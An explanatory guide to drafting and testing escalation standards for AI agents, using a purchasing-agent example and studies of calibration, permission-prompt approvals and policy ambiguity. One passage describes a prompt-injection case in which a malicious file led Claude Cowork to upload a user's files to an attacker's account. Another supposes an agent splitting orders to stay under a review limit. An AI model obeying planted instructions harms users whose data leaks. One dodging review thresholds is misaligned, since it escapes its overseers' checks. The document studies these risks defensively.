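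### Where the counts come from

Past approvals may reflect habit, so somebody has to judge the orders again to find the bad ones. Bad orders are rare, so finding 50 of them would mean reading about 2,500 orders, at a cost of $25,000.

It takes less work to use two samples, one for each kind of error. Anthropic tested auto mode's check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and it needlessly blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 harmful actions from real sessions, it let through 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The harmful actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. A purchasing manager who collects bad orders from returned goods and disputed invoices will also miss the ones nobody noticed.

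An author who keeps adjusting a rule until it handles last quarter's orders perfectly will end up with exceptions that fit only last quarter. To help avoid this, the author can draft the rule on half of the records and count its errors on the other half.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic first put the share of Claude Code permission prompts that users approve at 93%, and in August 2026 at 97%. Such a high approval rate doesn't show that the prompts are needless or that the company could drop them. In the purchasing example, a perfectly careful manager under the $500 rule approves 138 of 150 requests, or 92%, and the 12 refusals prevent $12,000 of losses for $1,500 of the manager's time. Under the $200 rule, the same manager approves 96%.

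The approval rate also shows little about how well people review. A manager who misses a fifth of the bad orders under the $200 rule approves 96.8% of requests instead of 96%. The difference is too small to notice, but the missed orders cost the company $3,200 a week. Similarly, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so some of them had switched from approving each action to stepping in when needed.

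Needless alerts and careless responses can occur together. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined the patient records behind 382 medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts. Most of these overrides were justified, because only 28 of the alerts suited the patient's condition, but the doctors also overrode 15 of those 28. The researchers had chosen types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the 92.9% is probably higher than the rate for all alerts.

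The hospital's log was misleading too. After many of the alerts it recorded as accepted, the doctor entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. A purchasing log could be misleading in the same way if the agent places a refused order again the next day and the manager approves it. To learn how many approvals were right, a company has to review a sample of them again or plant requests it knows are bad, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

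### How a bad rule shows itself

A test on past decisions can't show how people or agents will behave once the rule exists. Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, studied US federal contracts, which officials can award by simpler procedures below a certain value. The number of contracts spiked just below the limit and dropped sharply just above it. Officials reduced the value of some contracts and gave up other purchases altogether, but they didn't seem to be splitting large contracts into small ones. Carril estimated that when the government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000, agencies awarded over 4,000 more contracts a year, worth $546 million.

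An AI agent might behave similarly, although this is an inference from a study of people. An agent that knows the $500 limit could avoid stopping by ordering fewer parts than the workshop needs or by placing two $400 orders instead of one for $800. Neither would appear in the count of needless escalations, because the agent never asked. The manager can look for these workarounds by comparing the number of orders just below and just above $500 with the numbers from before the rule. Some clustering just below the limit is normal, since suppliers often charge $499. If the cluster moves when the manager changes the limit, the limit is probably causing it.

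Banking law has dealt for decades with people who evade a numerical threshold. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and the law forbids customers to break up a sum to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. *Appendix G* of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's manual for US bank examiners says that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank should look into the account's history and the nature of the deposits before assuming structuring. The offence depends on the customer's purpose, so protecting even this simple rule from evasion requires judgment.

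In 1987 the Treasury also began requiring banks to add up cash transactions by or for the same person on the same day. But according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, some banks found the requirement unclear, and some law enforcement agencies found large combined reports on unrelated people unhelpful. A purchasing policy that counted all orders to one supplier in a week as a single order would stop the agent from splitting orders between days, but it would also make the agent ask whenever two departments bought from the same supplier.

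Exceptions can gradually grow to cover most of the cases a rule was meant to catch. If 135 of the 150 orders above $500 go to suppliers on an exempt list, the agent asks about only 15 of them. A manager can watch for this by tracking the share of orders above the limit that go through under an exception. Similarly, auto mode ignores users' standing permissions to run any Python script, because a script can do almost anything that the other rules forbid.

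The feature a rule relies on can also stop tracking the harm while the rule's wording stays the same. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO found that banks filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the government's main search portal. An adjusted limit would have cut reports by at least 90% every year. The parallel with escalation is partial, because a bank files its report without holding up the transaction.

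The 5.4% should be read as carefully as an approval rate, since a few of the reports may matter a great deal to an investigation. An earlier GAO report cited an estimate that doubling the limit would have cut the reports filed in 2018 by 65%, and law enforcement agencies worried about the information they would lose. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher limits that would also take into account how long a bank has known the customer. This second feature may separate ordinary business from crime better than the amount alone.

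Rules based on destinations can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's office assistant Claude Cowork could send data only to approved internet addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Anthropic describes an attack in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks whose account a request uses as well as where it goes. A purchasing rule that exempts an approved online marketplace has the same weakness, because anyone can open a shop there.

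## Writing an escalation standard and checking that a model can apply it

A standard can catch cases that its author never listed, such as an unknown shop on an approved marketplace. The author still has to decide what the agent should work out before each order. The agent could consider what its principal would want, much as people who act for others are legally expected to, or it could compare the expected downsides of acting with those of asking.

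### What the principal would want

The standard "Ask when the manager would want to be asked" resembles a test that courts apply to human agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law, an agent has authority to act only if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action. That belief must fit what the principal has communicated. An agent also has a duty to stay within that authority, so one who doubts whether the principal wants something done has good reason to ask first.

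An agent should go by the wishes of its particular principal. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute for them, and treats the agent's duty of loyalty as the benchmark for interpreting instructions. If a manager has said they prefer the present supplier, a purchasing agent should ask before switching, even if it is right that another is cheaper. The principal's wishes can also change, and under the Restatement an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If an agent is told in March to reorder pumps every month and the workshop that uses them closes in June, it should stop ordering and ask.

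Legally, an agent who wants the principal's consent to something that would otherwise breach its duties, such as accepting a benefit from a supplier, must also disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. These include facts that the agent should know, but not facts that the principal already knows or doesn't want to know. The principal can consent to a single act or to a type of act likely to come up in the ordinary course of the work.

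Although these provisions weren't written for AI agents, they suggest two things to include in an escalation standard. The standard should list what the agent must look up before it decides, because an agent that hasn't checked whether an order is a duplicate can't know that the manager would object to it. It should also let the manager approve a type of order in advance.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies agency law to AI, using the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, whether it must report on its activities, or when it must seek consent. Nobody will write out all the answers, so the agent has to fill the gaps as a reasonable reader would.

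*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains how courts judge whether behaviour is reasonable and proposes reasonable behaviour as an explicit goal for AI research. A court compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. The reasonable person differs from the average person, who sometimes does unreasonable things such as texting while driving. This matters for escalation because a model that learned from users' habitual approvals might infer that they don't mind what it does.

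In a 1907 contract case that Rane describes, an employee threatened to leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him to go ahead and not to worry, but later claimed he had meant only that they would discuss it another time. The court held the company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. By the same reasoning, a manager who tells an agent to "just get the pumps sorted" has probably authorised an ordinary purchase of pumps.

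In the other case, from 1864, two parties agreed on a shipment of cotton aboard the *Peerless* without realising that there were two ships of that name and that each party meant a different one. The court refused to enforce the contract because both readings were reasonable. An agent facing a similar ambiguity can ask which meaning is intended before it orders anything.

The test for the purchasing agent could read: "Check the supplier, the budget and recent orders for the same part. Ask the manager before ordering if a careful colleague who knew these facts and the manager's instructions and past decisions would expect the manager to want a say. Also ask when the instructions have two reasonable meanings that lead to different orders." People may still disagree about what this requires, and the company can test for that separately.

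### How sure the agent has to be

The careful colleague in that draft might think there was a one in 50 chance that the manager would object. The wording doesn't settle whether that is enough reason to ask, but an expected-cost test does.

Suppose the agent has chosen an action, and *p* is the probability that the manager would agree with it. If the agent acts, the expected cost is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what a mistake costs, or (1 − *p*) × error cost. If it asks, the company pays for one review. Asking is cheaper when:

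review cost < (1 − *p*) × error cost

Dividing by the error cost and rearranging gives the threshold:

ask when *p* < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

If a review costs $10 and the potential loss is $1,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection exceeds 1%. This is the same threshold used to decide whether a rule should cover a group of orders, but here the agent applies it to each order separately.

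The more a mistake would cost, the surer the agent needs to be before going ahead without a review. If a review costs $10, the agent needs to be 90% sure when a mistake would cost $100 and 99.95% sure when it would cost $20,000. If a mistake would cost less than the review, the agent should never ask.

An agent applying the cost test still has to work out what the manager wants, because *p* is the probability that the manager would agree. The test adds a threshold for how much doubt is too much, but only if somebody can put a price on the mistake. The mistake of placing an otherwise sound order with a supplier that is suing the company, for example, has no obvious price. The policy can use the reasonable-person wording for such cases and a figure for the rest, such as "Ask if there is more than a 1% chance that the manager would object."

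That instruction requires the agent to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost for a perfectly calibrated agent, and that the cost rises if the agent's estimates are consistently too high or too low.

With a threshold as high as 99%, even small biases in an agent's confidence can make it act or ask at the wrong times. A purchasing agent that overestimates its chance of being right by three percentage points will act on orders that have up to a 4% chance of being bad, risking an average loss of up to $40 to save a $10 review. An agent that underestimates its chance by one point will ask about every order that has any chance of being bad.

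### When the reviewer is sometimes wrong

The formula also assumes that the reviewer always gives the right answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption in a study of small AI models that can hand a task to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, handing over the task costs the review plus (1 − *q*) × error cost. Comparing that with the cost of carrying on, once the small model has finished its work, gives a lower threshold:

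ask when *p* < *q* − (review cost ÷ error cost)

With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time and a review that costs 1% as much as a mistake, the threshold falls from 99% to 94%, so the agent asks only when the chance of an objection exceeds 6%. If the agent is 97% sure of an order, sending it to this reviewer makes a bad outcome more likely.

Applying this to the purchasing manager is an inference that depends on which mistakes the manager makes. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of order refuses many good ones. The manager in the example may instead approve some bad orders but never refuse a good one. In that case, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a bad order, multiplied by the share of bad orders the manager catches, exceeds 1%. If the manager catches 95% of them, the threshold stays close to 99%. It falls to 98% if the manager catches half, and to about 93%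 if the manager catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

A reviewer may also do worse on the cases that most need review. Shaikh tested the approach on 257 programming tasks, using a small coding model and a larger one from the same family. The larger model solved 80.9% of the tasks, but only 55.7% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed. A company that wants to know how good its reviewer is should test it on the orders the agent would send it, since its accuracy on all orders may be higher.

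Shaikh's small model could also hand over a task partway through, when its running estimate of its chance of success fell below a threshold. The estimate was based on the model's uncertainty about each word of its answer. At one threshold, it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Together the two models solved 74.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. They used about the same amount of computing as the small model alone because it no longer finished answers that were likely to fail.

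Stopping early means relying on a weaker estimate, which in this test was little better than chance at the start of an answer and improved as the answer grew. An agent that asks before assembling a 40-line order wastes less work if the manager refuses, but it has less information when deciding whether to ask. These figures come from one test with one pair of small models, so they may not hold elsewhere.

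Shaikh calls an agent's confident mistakes the central weakness of any such scheme. In a simulation, when 30% of the tasks the small model was going to fail gave the same signals as tasks it was going to solve, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed help just as often. Changing the threshold can't fix this. If a duplicate order looks exactly like the regular monthly one, the agent needs another fact, such as the date of the last order.

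### What the tests of models found

Nay tested language models on fiduciary duty in 2023, when researchers were still asking whether a model could apply a legal standard at all. Nay began with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and took the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model broke each opinion into steps, recording the situation, what the fiduciary did, and whether the court viewed the action favourably. The model also filtered out opinions it classified as unsuitable, leaving just over 500. Nay then gave the tested models the situation and the action and had them predict the court's view.

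The newest model scored 78%, well above the 50% or so that always giving the same answer would have scored. The oldest model scored 27%, partly because models could answer "unsure", which was never correct. The 78% is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the same model had prepared the questions, and paralegals had not yet finished checking them.

Nay also asked each model how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The newest model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 81% when Nay counted just the answers with a confidence above 50. Its confidence was therefore a poor guide to which answers needed a second look, and an escalation standard depends on identifying those answers. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have also moved on to the harder question of whether a model can tell when to hand over a decision.

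In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this directly on eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. The main tasks, drawn from four large sets of records, were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model first made a prediction and then, in the same conversation, chose to act on it or escalate to a person.

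To separate a model's risk tolerance from its estimate of its own ability, the researchers told it, with each case, how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that type. For example, they might say that lenders approve 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half of its decisions, which they call its implicit threshold.

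The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%. GPT-5-mini, at 53%, tended to act even when its prediction was little better than a guess. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, so by the fitted line they would escalate more than half of their decisions even with a perfectly accurate signal. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

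The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. By the formula, though, a threshold of 53% suits a mistake that costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 91% suits a mistake that costs about 11 times as much. In the purchasing example a mistake costs 100 times as much, so GPT-5-mini would need clear instructions to escalate often enough.

The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Averages can mislead here. For example, GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, and a model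 might escalate less without the signal for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Stating the costs helped when the models could also reason at length. The researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model made the right choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
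|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B gained almost nothing from being told the costs of mistakes and reviews alone, or from more reasoning alone. With more reasoning, it predicted better but escalated less, so it acted too often. The drafter of an escalation policy should therefore state both costs and let the agent reason before it decides. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so the exact gains are uncertain.

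Further training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was greater than 1. The model then chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases on every set of records, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

Without the signal, the model's score on the hotel and loan records fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. With the cost ratio of four, where the answer depends most on that figure, it scored between 48% and 68%. Training had taught the model to use a probability it was given, but not to estimate one, which is harder.

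A purchasing agent rarely receives such a signal, but the company may be able to supply one from its records. If the manager objected to three of the last 400 orders for a type of part, the rate is 0.75% and the agent can go ahead unless something else looks wrong. If the manager objected to nine, the rate is 2.25% and the agent should ask. This works only for orders common enough to have a record, and a detailed rule is likely to be worth writing for those same orders.

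Escalation decisions are also harder in practice than in the experiment. Every task was a choice between two answers, whereas a purchasing agent can change the quantity, split the order or look for another supplier. The costs were known and fixed. The study treated the human answer as correct, so escalating always solved the problem at the cost of a review, but a purchasing manager may approve a bad order. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may have quite different thresholds.

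### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and shows that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its requests for clarification rose faster. Cosmic, a software vendor, puts the figures for the most complex goals at 16.4% of turns for clarification and 7.1% for interruptions.

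An agent with some sense of its own uncertainty would behave this way, but so would one that asked more questions whenever a task was long. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, that some questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the count. The count also omits occasions when the agent should have asked and didn't. If the need to ask were five times as great on complex tasks, an agent that asked only twice as often would be asking less relative to the need.

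The reasons an agent stops are more informative than the number of stops. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Another 12% were to request missing passwords or access, which takes no judgment because the agent can't continue without them.

Some user interruptions may reflect missed escalations. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those users were probably answering a question the agent should have asked, though others may not have thought of the point until they saw the work. Claude itself classified the reasons for both kinds of stop. Nearly all the work was software development, so the shares may differ for a purchasing agent.

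### Checking the agent on the principal's own decisions

To find out whether an agent stops at the right moments, someone has to judge the cases where it didn't stop as well as those where it did. Suppose the purchasing agent estimates the chance that the manager would object to each of one week's 1,000 orders, and the manager then judges every order without seeing the estimates. The invented results here match those for the standard in the earlier comparison of costs, where the agent escalates 60 orders and lets four bad ones through.

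| Agent's estimate of the chance of an objection | Orders | Manager objected | Actual rate | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | Acts |
| 0.5% to 1% | 140 | 2 | 1.4% | Acts |
| 1% to 10% | 30 | 3 | 10% | Asks |
| Above 10% | 30 | 13 | 43% | Asks |

The agent sorts the orders well, but it is overconfident in the second row, where the manager objected to more than 1% of the orders it let through. Also asking about those 140 orders would cost $1,400 and prevent $2,000 of losses. The manager can do this by telling the agent to ask whenever its estimate exceeds 0.5%, without changing the rest of the wording.

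Two objections are too few to justify the change, however, because the true rate in that row could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Ten weeks of similar results would narrow the range to roughly 0.9% to 2.2%, which would make a rate above 1% likely but not certain. Checking a threshold close to 100% takes a lot of evidence, and a manager who can't collect that much may do better to ask about the whole row for a while and see how many orders turn out to be bad.

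Calibration alone isn't enough. The manager objects to 20 orders in 1,000, so an agent that gave every order a 2% chance of an objection would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ask about all of them. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened, counting an objection as 1 and no objection as 0. The score improves both when the estimates match the real rates and when they separate good orders from bad ones.

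The company also has to repeat the check whenever it switches models, even to a larger one from the same developer. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini had implicit thresholds 38 points apart, so the same wording could produce many questions from one and almost none from the other.

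## Testing whether different readers apply the wording the same way

Two models that need the same degree of confidence before acting can still read an instruction differently. "Ask before deleting customer data" looks like a rule, but it doesn't specify whether moving old accounts to an archive, overwriting a phone number or canceling a backup counts as deleting. It also doesn't specify whether customer data includes the email address of someone who asked for a quote but never bought anything. The person who wrote the instruction knows what they meant, so they may not notice these gaps until other people and models apply it.

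*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Deleting" is ambiguous because it could mean removing a record from the live system or destroying every copy. "Old accounts" is vague because no particular age makes an account old. A definition can settle which meaning the author intended and still leave borderline cases.

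### How models fill the gaps

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for gaps in the written policies of a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks, each with one expected result. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but another clause lets every passenger change cabin. The policy doesn't settle whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents tried this and others refused, and Cao considers both defensible. The policy also allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents generally thought they had to change or cancel the reservation before paying compensation, but the benchmark expected them to pay without doing either. On one such task, three models made four attempts each and none got the expected result.

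Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like these. The models succeeded on 37% of attempts at those seven and 51% of attempts at the rest. Seven tasks are too few to rule out that they were simply harder. But GPT-5, which did best on the other tasks, had the largest drop in success rate on these seven, which suggests difficulty wasn't the main reason for the difference.

The benchmark's retail policy had gaps too, but they affected none of its 114 tasks because the software rejected the actions that readers could have disagreed about. A company can also use software as a safeguard. If its database keeps every deleted record for 30 days, a disagreement about what "deleting" means does less harm.

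Real policies produce similar disagreements. Amazon's return policy requires items to be in "unused condition". Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, wrote 40 return requests that depend on unclear points in that policy and gave them to four models, which could refund, refuse, replace or escalate to a person. The models reached different outcomes on the same requests. Each agreed with itself more often than with the others, so chance doesn't explain all of the difference. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. Simulated customers who were extraverted or neurotic got better outcomes than agreeable ones, so test cases should vary details that ought not to matter, such as the tone of a request.

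### Running the test

Diver's method of giving hypothetical cases to a sample of readers also works for a single clause. The cases can be borderline, and the readers can include models as well as people.

Cao's four checks on a clause are a good source of test cases. Cao asks whether the clause covers the situation, whether it handles edge cases, whether it fits with the other clauses, and whether it assumes something it doesn't state. For the deletion clause, cancelling a backup tests coverage, and overwriting a single phone number tests an edge case. If another clause requires the agent to clear out test files every Friday, a test file containing real customers' addresses tests how the two clauses fit together.

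The principal should answer every case before seeing anyone else's answers. The readers should include the model that will run the agent, models from other developers, and some of the people who will work with the agent. Each model should get each case in a fresh conversation, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, provide a way to score the answers. They ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers no to both, or yes to both, counts as half a vote each way. If *p* is the resulting share of votes on one side, the disagreement on that case is:

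disagreement = 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A case scores 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly, and the policy's ambiguity is the average score over all cases. That average depends on the cases and readers chosen, so it can be used to compare two drafts tested in the same way but means little on its own.

Suppose the company also has an agent that maintains its customer records, and ten readers apply the deletion clause to six cases. The results are invented.

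| Case | Readers who would ask | Disagreement | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase an account and its order history | 10 | 0 | Ask |
| Move five-year-old accounts to an archive | 5 | 1.00 | Go ahead |
| Merge two records and discard the older address | 4 | 0.96 | Ask |
| Replace a phone number the customer has corrected | 1 | 0.36 | Go ahead |
| Delete a test file with copies of 200 email addresses | 7 | 0.84 | Go ahead |
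| Cancel the nightly backup of customer records | 0 | 0 | Ask |

The average disagreement is 0.53, and the readers gave the manager's answer only 31 times out of 60. All ten readers gave the same wrong answer in the backup case, so a test that measured only agreement would have missed the error. Cancelling a backup deletes nothing that day, but the manager cares whether the company could lose its records.

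The author could revise the clause to read "Ask before any action that could leave the company without a copy of a customer's contact details, orders or messages, including any change to backups. Correcting a detail at the customer's request does not count." This wording fits the manager's answers in all six cases. As with a rule drafted from past orders, though, the author should keep half the cases for a second round. With 40 cases at six minutes each, the test would take about four hours of the manager's time, or $400.

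Dong and colleagues found that asking a model how clear a policy is works poorly as a substitute for testing it on cases. They wrote 20 university policies on speech, and 30 American adults applied each one to 20 real campus disputes. When simulated readers judged the same cases, their scores ranked the policies in a similar order to the people's, with a correlation of 0.48. A model's direct ratings of each policy's ambiguity were only weakly related to the people's scores. On another set of policies, which the researchers designed to sound clear but divide readers, or the reverse, direct ratings came out in nearly the opposite order. Because the 0.48 correlation is moderate and comes from one subject area, simulated readers are better for finding troublesome cases than for replacing people.

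Percentage agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If two readers each want to ask in 5% of cases, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 92% is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could be, here (92 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. One model judged whether responses were refusals, in English and in five translations, and its verdicts matched 99.89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar corrected measure, was 0.00 because almost none of the responses were refusals. Such measures can also look too low when one answer dominates, so the paper reports both percentage agreement and alpha. Choosing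 cases in which the manager's answers divide roughly evenly avoids most of the problem.

### Correcting the clause or the case

A policy author who finds a disputed case can add a ruling on that case or change the clause. Cao compared the airline tasks with a later release of the benchmark, whose maintainers had revised all seven affected tasks but not the policy. They allowed upgrading and then changing a flight in one task and refused it in another. Adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both tasks and any future ones of the same kind.

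*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) puts the corrections in the agent's memory instead. The agent keeps notes on how to read the policy for each tool it uses, and revises them after feedback in tests before deployment. On scenarios with deliberate gaps in the policy, the notes closed up to 82% of the distance between the agent and a human who knew the true requirements, while memory systems that treated the written policy as final almost never succeeded. In an escalation policy, however, an auditor or a replacement model would read the old wording without the notes, so the notes may be more useful as a list of clauses to rewrite.

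### Narrowing disagreement among models

Better wording and instructions on how to read it can both reduce disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested both on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five models from three developers judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in over 85%.

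The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to interpret them, using 12 methods based on those courts apply to statutes. One method keeps to the narrow meaning of the words, and another reads them broadly in light of their purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no prescribed method. The best method varied by rule, and agreement on some rules improved under only a few methods.

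An escalation policy could include a similar instruction, such as "read this clause in light of its purpose, which is to avoid losing records". Without such an instruction, the models in the study tended to read rules broadly. An agent with the same tendency would be more careful when it reads "deleting" but less careful when it reads an exemption, so the policy might prescribe broad readings for clauses that require asking and narrow ones for exceptions. The study concerned chatbot responses, so applying its findings to agents is an inference.

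For the rewriting test, the researchers used one model with each of the 12 methods as 12 readers. A second model proposed new wordings for five disputed rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all readers agree. When "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. When a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture became one that they must not "promote or condone" it, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

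The second change shows how a rewrite can increase agreement by replacing a requirement with one that is easier to judge. A response that describes torture neutrally satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that meanings can shift and that consistent readings may not match what the rulemaker intended.

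### When readers agree on the wrong answer

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, measured how far agreement and correctness can diverge. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, classified single conditions taken from rules as either ones a fixed check could settle or ones that required judgment, which is in effect the distinction between rules and standards. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of at least 0.92. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

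Rhodes then gave the models much more detailed instructions, with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The table shows the share of conditions on which the models weren't unanimous.

| Source of the conditions | Short instructions | Fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 34% |
| FINRA guidance | 52% | 32% |
| A credit agent's own rules | 33% | 33% |

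Before rounding, the falls were 30.9 points for the AI Act and 19.6 points for FINRA. The total for the agent's rules stayed the same only because 12 conditions became disputed while 12 others became unanimous.

On the legal texts, the fuller instructions produced a new consensus on 71 conditions, which was correct 57.7% of the time. Where the models had already agreed under the short instructions, they were correct 88.8% of the time. The 71 conditions were harder, so the models' earlier majority vote on those same conditions is a fairer comparison. That vote was correct 49.3% of the time, so the fuller instructions helped a little overall, but always answering "a fixed check can settle it" would have scored 74.6%.

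Thirty of the 71 new agreements were wrong. In each of these cases, at least one model had switched away from the right answer, since there were only two possible answers and the models had been split. In 29 of the 30, the models agreed that a condition needed judgment when a fixed check would have done. For an escalation policy, this kind of error would mostly cause unnecessary reviews.

The choice of examples also mattered. When Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, the new consensus was right 75.9% of the time and covered a partly different set of conditions. An author who adds examples to a clause should therefore retest it with a second set, to see whether readers have learned the principle or are copying the examples.

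The models made the opposite mistake on the credit agent's rules. They unanimously classified 41 conditions as suitable for a fixed check, but seven of those needed judgment. One rule forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. The rule looks mechanical because the record has a field for consent, but the agent fills in that field itself.

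These results are limited because the agent's rules came from a single system and supplied only 73 conditions, and because a model, not a person, assigned the correct answers for the legal texts. Newer models may do better. Still, the study gives good reason to compare readers' interpretations with the principal's as well as with one another's.

### Silent choices between readings

Testing can reveal disagreement between readers, but in use, one model applies the clause and the principal sees only the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the people who would normally argue over its meaning. An agent that takes "deleting" to mean destroying every copy could archive 3,000 accounts without asking, and the manager would have no sign that the agent had chosen between readings.

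They criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement as noise to remove. In their view, when models disagree about what benefits humanity, the split shows that reasonable people differ, and a unanimous panel could be more troubling because it would hide the choice. The objection is weaker for an escalation policy, because a principal is entitled to decide what its own agent must ask about, but it does apply when the principal hasn't decided. If the manager hesitates over the archive case, the manager has to decide it before better wording can help.

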